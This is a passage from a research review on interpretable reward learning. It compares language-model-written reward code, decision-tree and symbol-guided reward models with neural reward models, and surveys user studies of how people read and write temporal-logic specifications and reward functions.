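*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested reward code directly against neural reward models. Its method resembles Eureka but replaces the fitness function with human comparisons. GPT-4 writes six reward functions, an agent trains with each, and a person watches the six resulting videos and selects the best and the worst. GPT-4 then receives the reward functions behind those two videos and writes six more. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. After five rounds, the person needs another four comparisons to choose the overall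 winner, for a total of 5 × 9 + 4 = 49 comparisons.

The neural reward models came from three standard methods, PrefPPO, PEBBLE and SURF. A program simulated the person's choices in all the tests. The table shows the best of the three neural methods on each task and a version of ICPL without feedback, in which GPT-4 wrote 30 functions. Higher scores are better, but the scale differs between tasks.

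| Task | Neural, 49 comparisons | Neural, 15,000 comparisons | Code without feedback | ICPL, 49 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −1.07 | −0.23 | −0.041 | −0.020 |
| Anymal (robotic dog) | −1.34 | −0.73 | −0.016 | −0.007 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 5.99 | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 |
| Humanoid | 3.67 | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 |
| Franka (opening a cabinet) | 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shadow Hand | 0.26 | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 |
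| Allegro Hand | 0.20 | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 |

ICPL did better with 49 comparisons than any neural method with 15,000. On two simpler tasks, all the methods reached the same score.

Even without feedback, GPT-4's reward code beat every neural method on all seven tasks. Feedback accounts for only 5% of ICPL's lead over the best neural method on Allegro Hand, and 29% on Shadow Hand. GPT-4 could already write a roughly good reward for turning an object, while the neural models had to learn one from scratch. On Ant, however, feedback accounts for 77% of the lead.

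The scoring probably also favoured the reward code. Yu and colleagues report the best result from five experiments. ICPL trained 30 agents in each experiment, so its score is the best of 150, whereas the neural methods apparently trained one agent per experiment. This difference matters less on the two robot hands, where the gap in scores is very large, than on Ant or Humanoid.

Five volunteers later replaced the simulated person, each on one of five tasks, and GPT-4o replaced GPT-4. The results were mostly a little worse than with simulated choices, but by the researchers' count they still improved on the code without feedback in three of the five tasks.

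A language model can also contribute knowledge without writing code. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) uses GPT-4o-mini instead of a person to compare pairs of attempts, and trains a reward model on those comparisons. GPT-4o-mini had trouble comparing two failed attempts. A reward model trained this way would have been a fairer baseline for ICPL, because both methods would have used a language model.

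### A decision tree learned from comparisons

A decision tree can calculate rewards with yes-or-no questions, much as RAEL's trees calculate Q-values. Each leaf, or possible outcome of the questions, has its own reward. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2021) learned such trees from the same kind of comparisons that neural reward models use. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) improved the method and tested it on a simulated jet. In one task, the jet had to follow another aircraft through random turns while keeping it in sight and at the right distance.

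The method first uses the Bradley–Terry model to give each flight a score that fits the comparisons, then divides this score evenly among the flight's steps. The reward of a leaf is the average score of the steps in it.

Suppose there are three flights of 20 steps each. Flight A has a score of 20, B has 10 and C has 0, so each step is worth 1 in A, 0.5 in B and 0 in C. The thresholds in this example come from one of the learned trees, but the flights are made up.

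| Leaf | Steps from A | Steps from B | Steps from C | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude below 50 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Altitude at least 50, distance below 43.3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Altitude at least 50, distance at least 43.3 | 10 | 20 | 10 | (10 × 1 + 20 × 0.5 + 10 × 0) / 40 = 0.5 |

With these rewards, the flights earn 15, 10 and 5, so the tree ranks them correctly. To choose a question, the method tries every combination of feature and threshold and keeps the one that gets the most comparisons right. Once the tree is large enough, the method removes the questions that add little.

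Dividing a score evenly among the steps can penalize the wrong steps. Flight C probably did badly because it flew too low, but its ten steps at a safe altitude also count as zero, which lowers the reward of the third leaf. Such errors tend to average out over many flights, unless two things nearly always happen together.

This happened in a driving task for which Bewley and Lecue collected comparisons from 62 people. In most of the recordings where the car reached the goal, it had driven straight ahead. The tree rewarded reaching the goal, but it also penalised leaving a narrow corridor and, within the corridor, rewarded facing away from the goal. Some of the trained agents stayed in the corridor, and the researchers could see why from the thresholds in the tree.

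### Trees and neural networks with the same data

The aircraft experiments are the cleanest comparison of the two kinds of model. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023), a later paper on these experiments, says that only the reward model differed by design. Trees and networks both learned from 1,000 simulated comparisons of 200 flights, with the same features and the same agent.

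Bewley and colleagues measured how far each agent fell short of one trained with the true reward, on a scale where 0 means it did equally well and 1 means it did no better than random. The median shortfall over ten runs was 0.000 with networks and 0.120 with trees for flying in formation, −0.030 and 0.040 for the pursuit, and 0.014 and 0.050 for landing. The trees had about 20 leaves, few enough for a person to read, but agents trained with them did somewhat worse on every task.

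On two of the tasks, the trees predicted the comparisons more accurately than the networks, yet the agents using the trees flew worse. One possible reason is that a tree gives the same reward everywhere within a leaf. In the pursuit task, the ideal distance was 20, but the best tree had no threshold below 43.3, so moving from 40 to 20 earned no extra reward. Such details don't always matter, since the agent using this tree did slightly better than one using the true reward. The gap between trees and networks was widest in formation flying, where the true reward was a linear function, which a tree can only approximate in steps.

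The gap usually shrank when the researchers gave the models less data or more mistaken comparisons. Both still worked well with up to about 20% of the comparisons mistaken.

*Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) extended the idea to images. At each branch of the tree, a small formula or network calculates the probability of going left or right, so the whole tree can learn in the same way as a neural network. If a state has a 70% probability of reaching a leaf worth 1 and a 30% probability of reaching one worth 0, the soft reward is the weighted average, 0.7. The hard reward is the value of the most probable leaf, 1, and is the only one of the two that follows a single path a person can trace.

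| Environment | Measure | Neural network | Tree, soft | Tree, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, balancing a pole on a cart | Average return, at most 200 | 156 | 191 | 200 |
| Grid with images of digits 0–3 | Share of the best possible return | 99.5% | 98.1% | 95.3% |
| Grid with images of digits 0–9 | Share of the best possible return | 97.7% | 97.3% | 92.9% |
| Breakout (Atari) | Score, average of the middle half of runs | 49 | 29 | 17 |
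| Beam Rider (Atari) | Score, average of the middle half of runs | 255 | 95 | 64 |

For the Atari games, the table shows results from the better of two ways of training the trees. The trees performed about as well as the neural reward models on the simple tasks but much worse on Atari. The tree for the digits 0–9 was also hard to interpret because it had four levels of questions.

In CartPole, the true reward required the agent to keep the pole upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. The comparisons came from random play, in which the pole usually fell before the cart reached that limit. The learned tree therefore depended mostly on the pole, which Kalra and Brown could see before training an agent. The neural network apparently had the same flaw. When the cart started near the limit, agents trained on either learned reward averaged between 8 and 21, compared with 172 for agents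 trained on the true reward.

The readable form exposed the error but didn't prevent it, because the comparisons lacked the necessary information. A person could have supplied that information by giving the instruction "keep the cart within 2.4 units of the centre". Such an instruction helps because of the information it contains, whether the reward function is a tree or a network.

### Symbols that guide a neural reward model

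In *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2022) kept the neural reward model and used symbols only to guide its training. Two extra networks estimate which moments in a clip mattered most. One predicts how the clip ends, and the other predicts which of two clips the person prefers. Training penalizes the reward model if it distributes its rewards very differently from these estimates.

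In the test, an agent had to cross an 8-by-8 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. The extra networks received eight propositions, one for each edge and corner, indicating whether the agent was there. With these inputs, the method learned a suitable reward from 40 simulated comparisons, while PEBBLE needed 96. A version whose extra networks received the agent's ordinary observations also led the agent to the goal, but its learned reward matched the true reward less closely.

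This comparison nearly isolates the effect of symbols, because the rest of the method stayed the same. But one of the eight propositions, "at the bottom right corner", described the goal's location, so whoever chose the vocabulary had marked the most important square in advance. A goal in the middle of the grid, where all eight propositions are false, would have been a harder test.

### What caused the differences

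Readable reward functions can have several advantages that have little to do with readability. The table lists the experiments that come closest to changing only one variable.

| Possible cause | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smoother reward | Soft or hard rewards from the same tree (Kalra and Brown) | Soft was 3 to 4 percentage points better on the grids and usually better on Atari |
| Knowledge from a language model | GPT-4o in place of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in MLREF (Liu and colleagues) | On three tasks, the average score fell to 41% of the original |
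| Access to internal state | Labels from images or from the simulator in RM-VLM (Parac and Ardon) | Much worse with images on one of four robot arm tasks, about equal on the others |
| Symbolic descriptions | Propositions or ordinary observations (Verma and Metcalf) | Propositions gave a more accurate reward |
| Tree structure | A tree or a neural network (Bewley and colleagues) | The network was slightly better |

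Denser rewards explain much of an agent's advantage when the agent it is compared with receives a reward only at the end of a task, as in most tests of ARM-FM. They don't explain ICPL's advantage over a neural reward model, which also gives a reward at every step.

The language model's knowledge is a better explanation for ICPL, but its effect is hard to separate from that of access to the simulator. GPT-4 read source code with names such as "goal_rot" and "fingertip_pos", which show what each variable means, while a neural reward model receives only the numbers. Cardenoso and Caarls got good results without source code, so a description in English may be enough. The test with GPT-4o doesn't separate the two effects either, because one language model may be better than another at writing code.

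There is little evidence that symbolic structure by itself improves performance. The aircraft tests isolate its effect best, and in those tests it made performance slightly worse. None of these studies gave reward code and a neural reward model the same knowledge and inputs.

### A jump that nobody could define

People can often recognise good behaviour without being able to define it. Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a reward that would make a simulated humanoid "jump like a real human". The robots usually got off the ground by lifting one leg and pushing off with the other, so height, the obvious measure, did not show whether a jump looked human.

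In the first round, a volunteer who judged the videos passed over a robot that left the ground this way and chose one that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs, although it never took off. In the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping. Of 20 other people, 17 preferred this jump to the best one from reward code without feedback.

The final reward was still readable code, but comparisons provided the information that improved it. Yu and colleagues didn't train a neural reward model on this task, so the experiment doesn't show which form of reward would have worked better. The evidence from chatbots is more direct. On general requests, where a good answer is similarly hard to define, the neural reward model Skywork did better than checklists.

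People can also convey some of this in words. Ma and colleagues had a person describe what was wrong with how a humanoid ran, and GPT-4 used the comments to revise the reward. Most of 20 people preferred the new agent's run to that of Eureka's original agent, although the new agent was a little slower.

Human comparisons of an agent's behavior are less reliable when success is easy to define but hard to see. Yu and colleagues left the robotic dog out of their tests with volunteers because people couldn't tell from a video whether it was following its commands. A program can check this by measuring how far the dog's actual speed is from the commanded speed.

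## How well people understand and correct symbolic instructions

A readable reward function, formula or automaton helps someone find a mistake only if they can work out what it will make the agent do. Many researchers assume people can do this, but few have checked.

In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021), Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues argue that agents should use symbols to communicate with people, taking advice and explaining themselves in concepts that people already use. They leave open whether an agent also needs symbols for its own reasoning, so a neural network can still make all the decisions. Without shared symbols, people would have to learn the agent's internal representations or exchange raw data with it, such as images and videos, which takes people a lot of effort in complex tasks.

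The concepts have to come from people. TALAR's 14 digits wouldn't qualify, because the system invented them for its own use. The agent also needs a classifier for each concept and a way to notice that a concept is missing. Suppose a person steers a robot around a wet patch of tiles, and the robot has concepts for "tile" and "carpet" but not for "wet". It may conclude that the person dislikes tiles, since that is the best explanation its vocabulary allows. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore suggest that the agent should always keep some doubt about its interpretation.

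In one system the paper describes, a user asks why the agent chose its plan over another. The system samples the agent's own model or simulator and looks for an explanation in the user's concepts, such as a condition that the other plan fails to meet. If it finds none, the vocabulary of concepts is probably incomplete. In another system, EXPAND, a person names the objects that matter, and an object detector marks them in the image for a network that learns from pixels. The paper's case for symbols rests on argument and examples like these, not on tests of how well people understand the explanations.

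### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Researchers use "interpretable" in at least four senses. The table applies each sense to an instruction to visit a purple zone and a green zone, in either order.

| What a person can do | Example |
|---|---|
| Read the formal version | Understand that ◇purple ∧ ◇green doesn't specify an order |
| Check the grounding | Find out whether "purple" is true exactly when the robot is in a purple zone |
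| Predict the behaviour | Know whether the robot will reach both zones, and by which route |
| Correct an error | Know what to change if the robot fails |

A person can manage the first two and still fail at the third. In the test by Jackermeier and colleagues where entering a purple zone removed all the green ones, StructLTL nearly always visited both colours, while GenZ-LTL did so only about half the time. Both agents received the same correct formula and labels, which don't indicate which agent will succeed. A person who knew why GenZ-LTL failed could instead write ◇(green ∧ ◇purple), which tells the agent to go to green first. But they would have to find the reason by watching the agent, since the original formula contains no mistake.

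### Deciding whether a formula guarantees success

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic makes systems interpretable. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors. Siu, Leahy and Mann then ran an experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the use of logic to specify and check systems.

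The participants judged rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without meeting any red players, who stood still. The rules were in signal temporal logic, which can also set time limits. Each participant saw 30 combinations of a map and a set of rules and chose one of three answers:

- Every plan that follows the rules wins.
- Some plans follow the rules but lose.
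- No plan can follow the rules.

Consider a simpler game in which blue only has to reach the flag within 30 steps and stay away from red. The rules might be

◇[0,30] flag ∧ □[0,20] ¬nearRed

The numbers in brackets are the steps each operator applies to. Blue can satisfy this formula and win by many routes. But it can also avoid red for 20 steps and then walk into a red player on step 25, so satisfying the formula doesn't guarantee a win.

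The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rules guaranteed a win, so someone who said every rule did would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer too, and were usually right about rules that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. Believing that a rule guarantees a win when it doesn't is the more dangerous mistake, because a person checking a robot mainly needs to find the ways it could fail.

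The rules appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and the format made no significant difference. People who knew more about formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). Those familiar with the field were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

The experiment measures something between reading rules and predicting behavior. Participants had to work out what the rules allow, but could assume that blue always follows them. A neural policy doesn't always follow its rules, so a real robot would be harder to predict. On the other hand, the participants were new to the task and had little reason to fear a mistake. Siu and colleagues had no comparison group with numerical rewards or neural networks, so the result doesn't show that symbols are harder to understand than the alternatives.

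### Common mistakes with "until" and "eventually"

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies how people misunderstand LTL. The idea came from a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL, and only two researchers from Brown University seemed to notice. After a preliminary round with 90 students, the team tested three groups who had all learned some LTL.

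| Group | Wrong when translating LTL into English | Wrong when translating English into LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their answers aloud | 24% | 47% |

People made errors about twice as often when writing formulas as when reading them. The formulas were short and described a panel of three lights or the features of a toy locomotive.

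A common mistake is to overlook that "until" in LTL requires its second condition to happen eventually. The formula ¬blue U red tells a robot to avoid blue until it reaches red, and it is false if the robot never reaches red. A robot that stops on a plain square and stays there forever has therefore violated the formula, although in everyday English it has obeyed the instruction because it never touched blue. About half of the larger student group misunderstood this, as did 9 of the 11 students in the smaller group and two of the researchers. Someone who only wanted to keep a robot off the blue squares could accidentally send it to look for red.

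Another mistake came up when people wrote a formula for "The red light is on in exactly one state". Several wrote

◇(red ∧ ○□¬red)

This means that at some point the light is on and then stays off for ever. Suppose the light is off, on, off, on, and then off for good. The formula is true because the light is on in the fourth state and never again, although it was also on in the second. The people who wrote this apparently assumed that "eventually" refers to the first time the light is on. A correct version is

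¬red U (red ∧ ○□¬red)

Now the light must stay off until the state in which it comes on for the last time, which rules out the earlier flash. Greenman and colleagues found the same mistake in a published robotics paper. A robot trained to press a button exactly once could satisfy the faulty formula by pressing it five times.

### Specifying goals and rewards

Numbers cause problems too. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) compared specifying goals with specifying rewards, mostly among people who had never taken an AI course. Participants watched a video of a simple task, such as a robot moving a suitcase, and had to specify an objective that would produce the same behaviour. To specify a goal, they chose which of six or seven propositions should be true at the end. To specify a reward, they filled in a table of points, for example 50 points for ending the task while "the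 robot is holding the suitcase" is true. Another group received a goal or reward and chose which of three videos matched it.

| Test | Goals correct | Rewards correct |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying an objective, original videos (15 people) | 18% | 47% |
| Specifying, with videos that show when a proposition becomes false (5 people) | 73% | 67% |
| Specifying, with points for propositions but not for actions (15 people, one task) | 67% | 67% |
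| Predicting behaviour (15 people) | 93% | 91% |

Goals scored poorly in the first test because participants often included intermediate steps, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase". The robot had put the suitcase down by the end, so the goal was impossible to achieve. The scoring also slightly favoured rewards, since a reward that allowed other behaviour still counted as correct, while an incomplete goal counted as wrong. Rewards that allowed other behaviour accounted for 9 of the 47 percentage points.

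People apparently wanted to describe a sequence of steps, but they could only list final conditions. A reward machine would let them describe the steps. Rani and colleagues suggest comparing reward machines with goals and rewards, which would usefully test whether people do better with symbols that fit how they think about a task.

Participants strongly preferred goals, even though they were no better at using them overall. Specifying a reward took 81% longer than specifying a goal and was more demanding (12.7 compared with 9.4 on a 20-point scale). The tasks were small and predictable, so people could think through every proposition, which may explain why they predicted behaviour so well.

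Even experts make mistakes when they design rewards. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to design a reward for an agent on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid hunger for as many steps as possible, but it can only eat when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty.

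One expert chose rewards of −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. Although this ranking looks sensible, the best policy when the food is nine steps from the water is to drink forever and never eat. On a trip that goes well, the agent earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points on the way to the food and about 10 while it eats, since it gets thirsty after ten steps on average. It then loses 9 points on the way back, when it is both hungry and thirsty, which leaves 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 on most steps and −1 on at most about one in ten, which averages at least 0.17 per step.

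Of the 30 experts, 16 submitted a reward that made the wrong policy optimal in at least some layouts. Most had ranked the four situations by how good they were, without considering how the points add up over time. The reward was easy to read, with only two propositions and four numbers, but its consequences were hard to predict. A reward machine with a loop that yields positive reward, like ARM-FM's for the robot arm, contains the same kind of mistake.

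The study also provides some evidence about correction. The experts tried about four rewards each, and half of them pointed out a specific error before making a change. But when Booth and colleagues retested 22 participants' rewards with three standard algorithms, they found that 15 participants had discarded a reward that worked much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. With one participant's earlier reward, a standard agent spent about 138,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes, compared with about 1,000 with the final reward. The final rewards may have worked better with the settings the participants used, but in that case it is hard for participants to know whether they have fixed the reward or only fitted it to one algorithm. Such revisions are normal practice. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight publications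 whose authors described their process had used trial and error.

### English, diagrams, examples and training

One way that might help people understand a formula is to translate it back into English, as Bayat and colleagues do before a robot moves. In the capture-the-flag experiment, participants liked the English text best, but it didn't make their answers measurably more accurate. The text removed the unfamiliar symbols, but participants still had to think through every plan the rules allowed, which was the hard part.

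A translation that follows fixed rules can also be hard to read. In *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) describe an online tutor they built. It translates common kinds of formula into ordinary English and the rest piece by piece, so ◇(n → □z) becomes "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds". They chose not to use a language model for this because it might produce a fluent but wrong translation.

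There is little evidence so far that diagrams help people understand symbolic instructions. The decision trees in the capture-the-flag experiment didn't improve accuracy, and participants disagreed about whether they were the easiest or hardest format. Siu and colleagues didn't test diagrams of automata, which may suit instructions with several steps better.

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether examples help. In a similar grid game, 55 people judged whether a set of rules guaranteed a win. Some had to draw routes before they answered. They needed three routes that followed the rules and won to answer yes, or one that followed the rules and lost to answer no. One group also had a program that checked whether their routes followed the rules.

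People who drew no routes were right 62% of the time, those who drew routes without feedback 66%, and those who drew them with feedback 67%. The differences were not statistically significant, but with only about 15 people per group in the analysis, the study could easily have missed a real gain of four or five percentage points. Hurley and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if a person in the feedback group gave up on drawing a route and guessed, which may have lowered that group's score. Guessing would be right half the time, so a person who is right two thirds of the time isn't a reliable safety check.

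The participants had to think of the revealing routes themselves, but a program can often find them. In this game, a program could even have answered the whole question, because the researchers had defined winning exactly. Winning was a stand-in for wishes that are harder to define, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". For these, a program can still show the person an example where two possible formulas give different results, and the person can choose the outcome they want.

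The tutor by Prasad and colleagues uses such examples when a learner picks a wrong formula. Suppose the instruction is "Whenever the engine is on, the headlight will be on then or later". The correct formula is □(engine → ◇headlight), but a learner picks engine → ◇headlight, which applies only to the first step. If the engine starts on the second step and the headlight never comes on, the learner's formula is true and the correct one is false. A person can see that this outcome breaks the instruction without knowing what □ means. Siu and colleagues also suggest showing people several sets of rules and asking which one is right, so that they can't simply approve the only one they see.

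The tutor also lets learners step through an example and see which parts of a formula are true at each point. It explains a misconception once a learner has made at least five mistakes. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them incorrectly. The most common mistake was to assume an "always" that the formula doesn't contain. Prasad and colleagues don't report whether people improved as they practiced with the tutor. Siu and colleagues cite earlier research in which years of experience with formal specifications predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. They suggest that training should include more practice in finding ways to break rules, as auditors do.

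Examples can also help people who design numerical rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how well a reward function's ranking of behaviours matches a person's own. The measure depends on the person giving preferences that reflect what they want.

The largest improvement in any of these experiments came from animations that Rani and colleagues added to their videos to show when a proposition became false. Only five people saw them, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A robot's interface could similarly display the current value of each proposition next to the camera image, which would also let the user catch mistakes in the labelling function.
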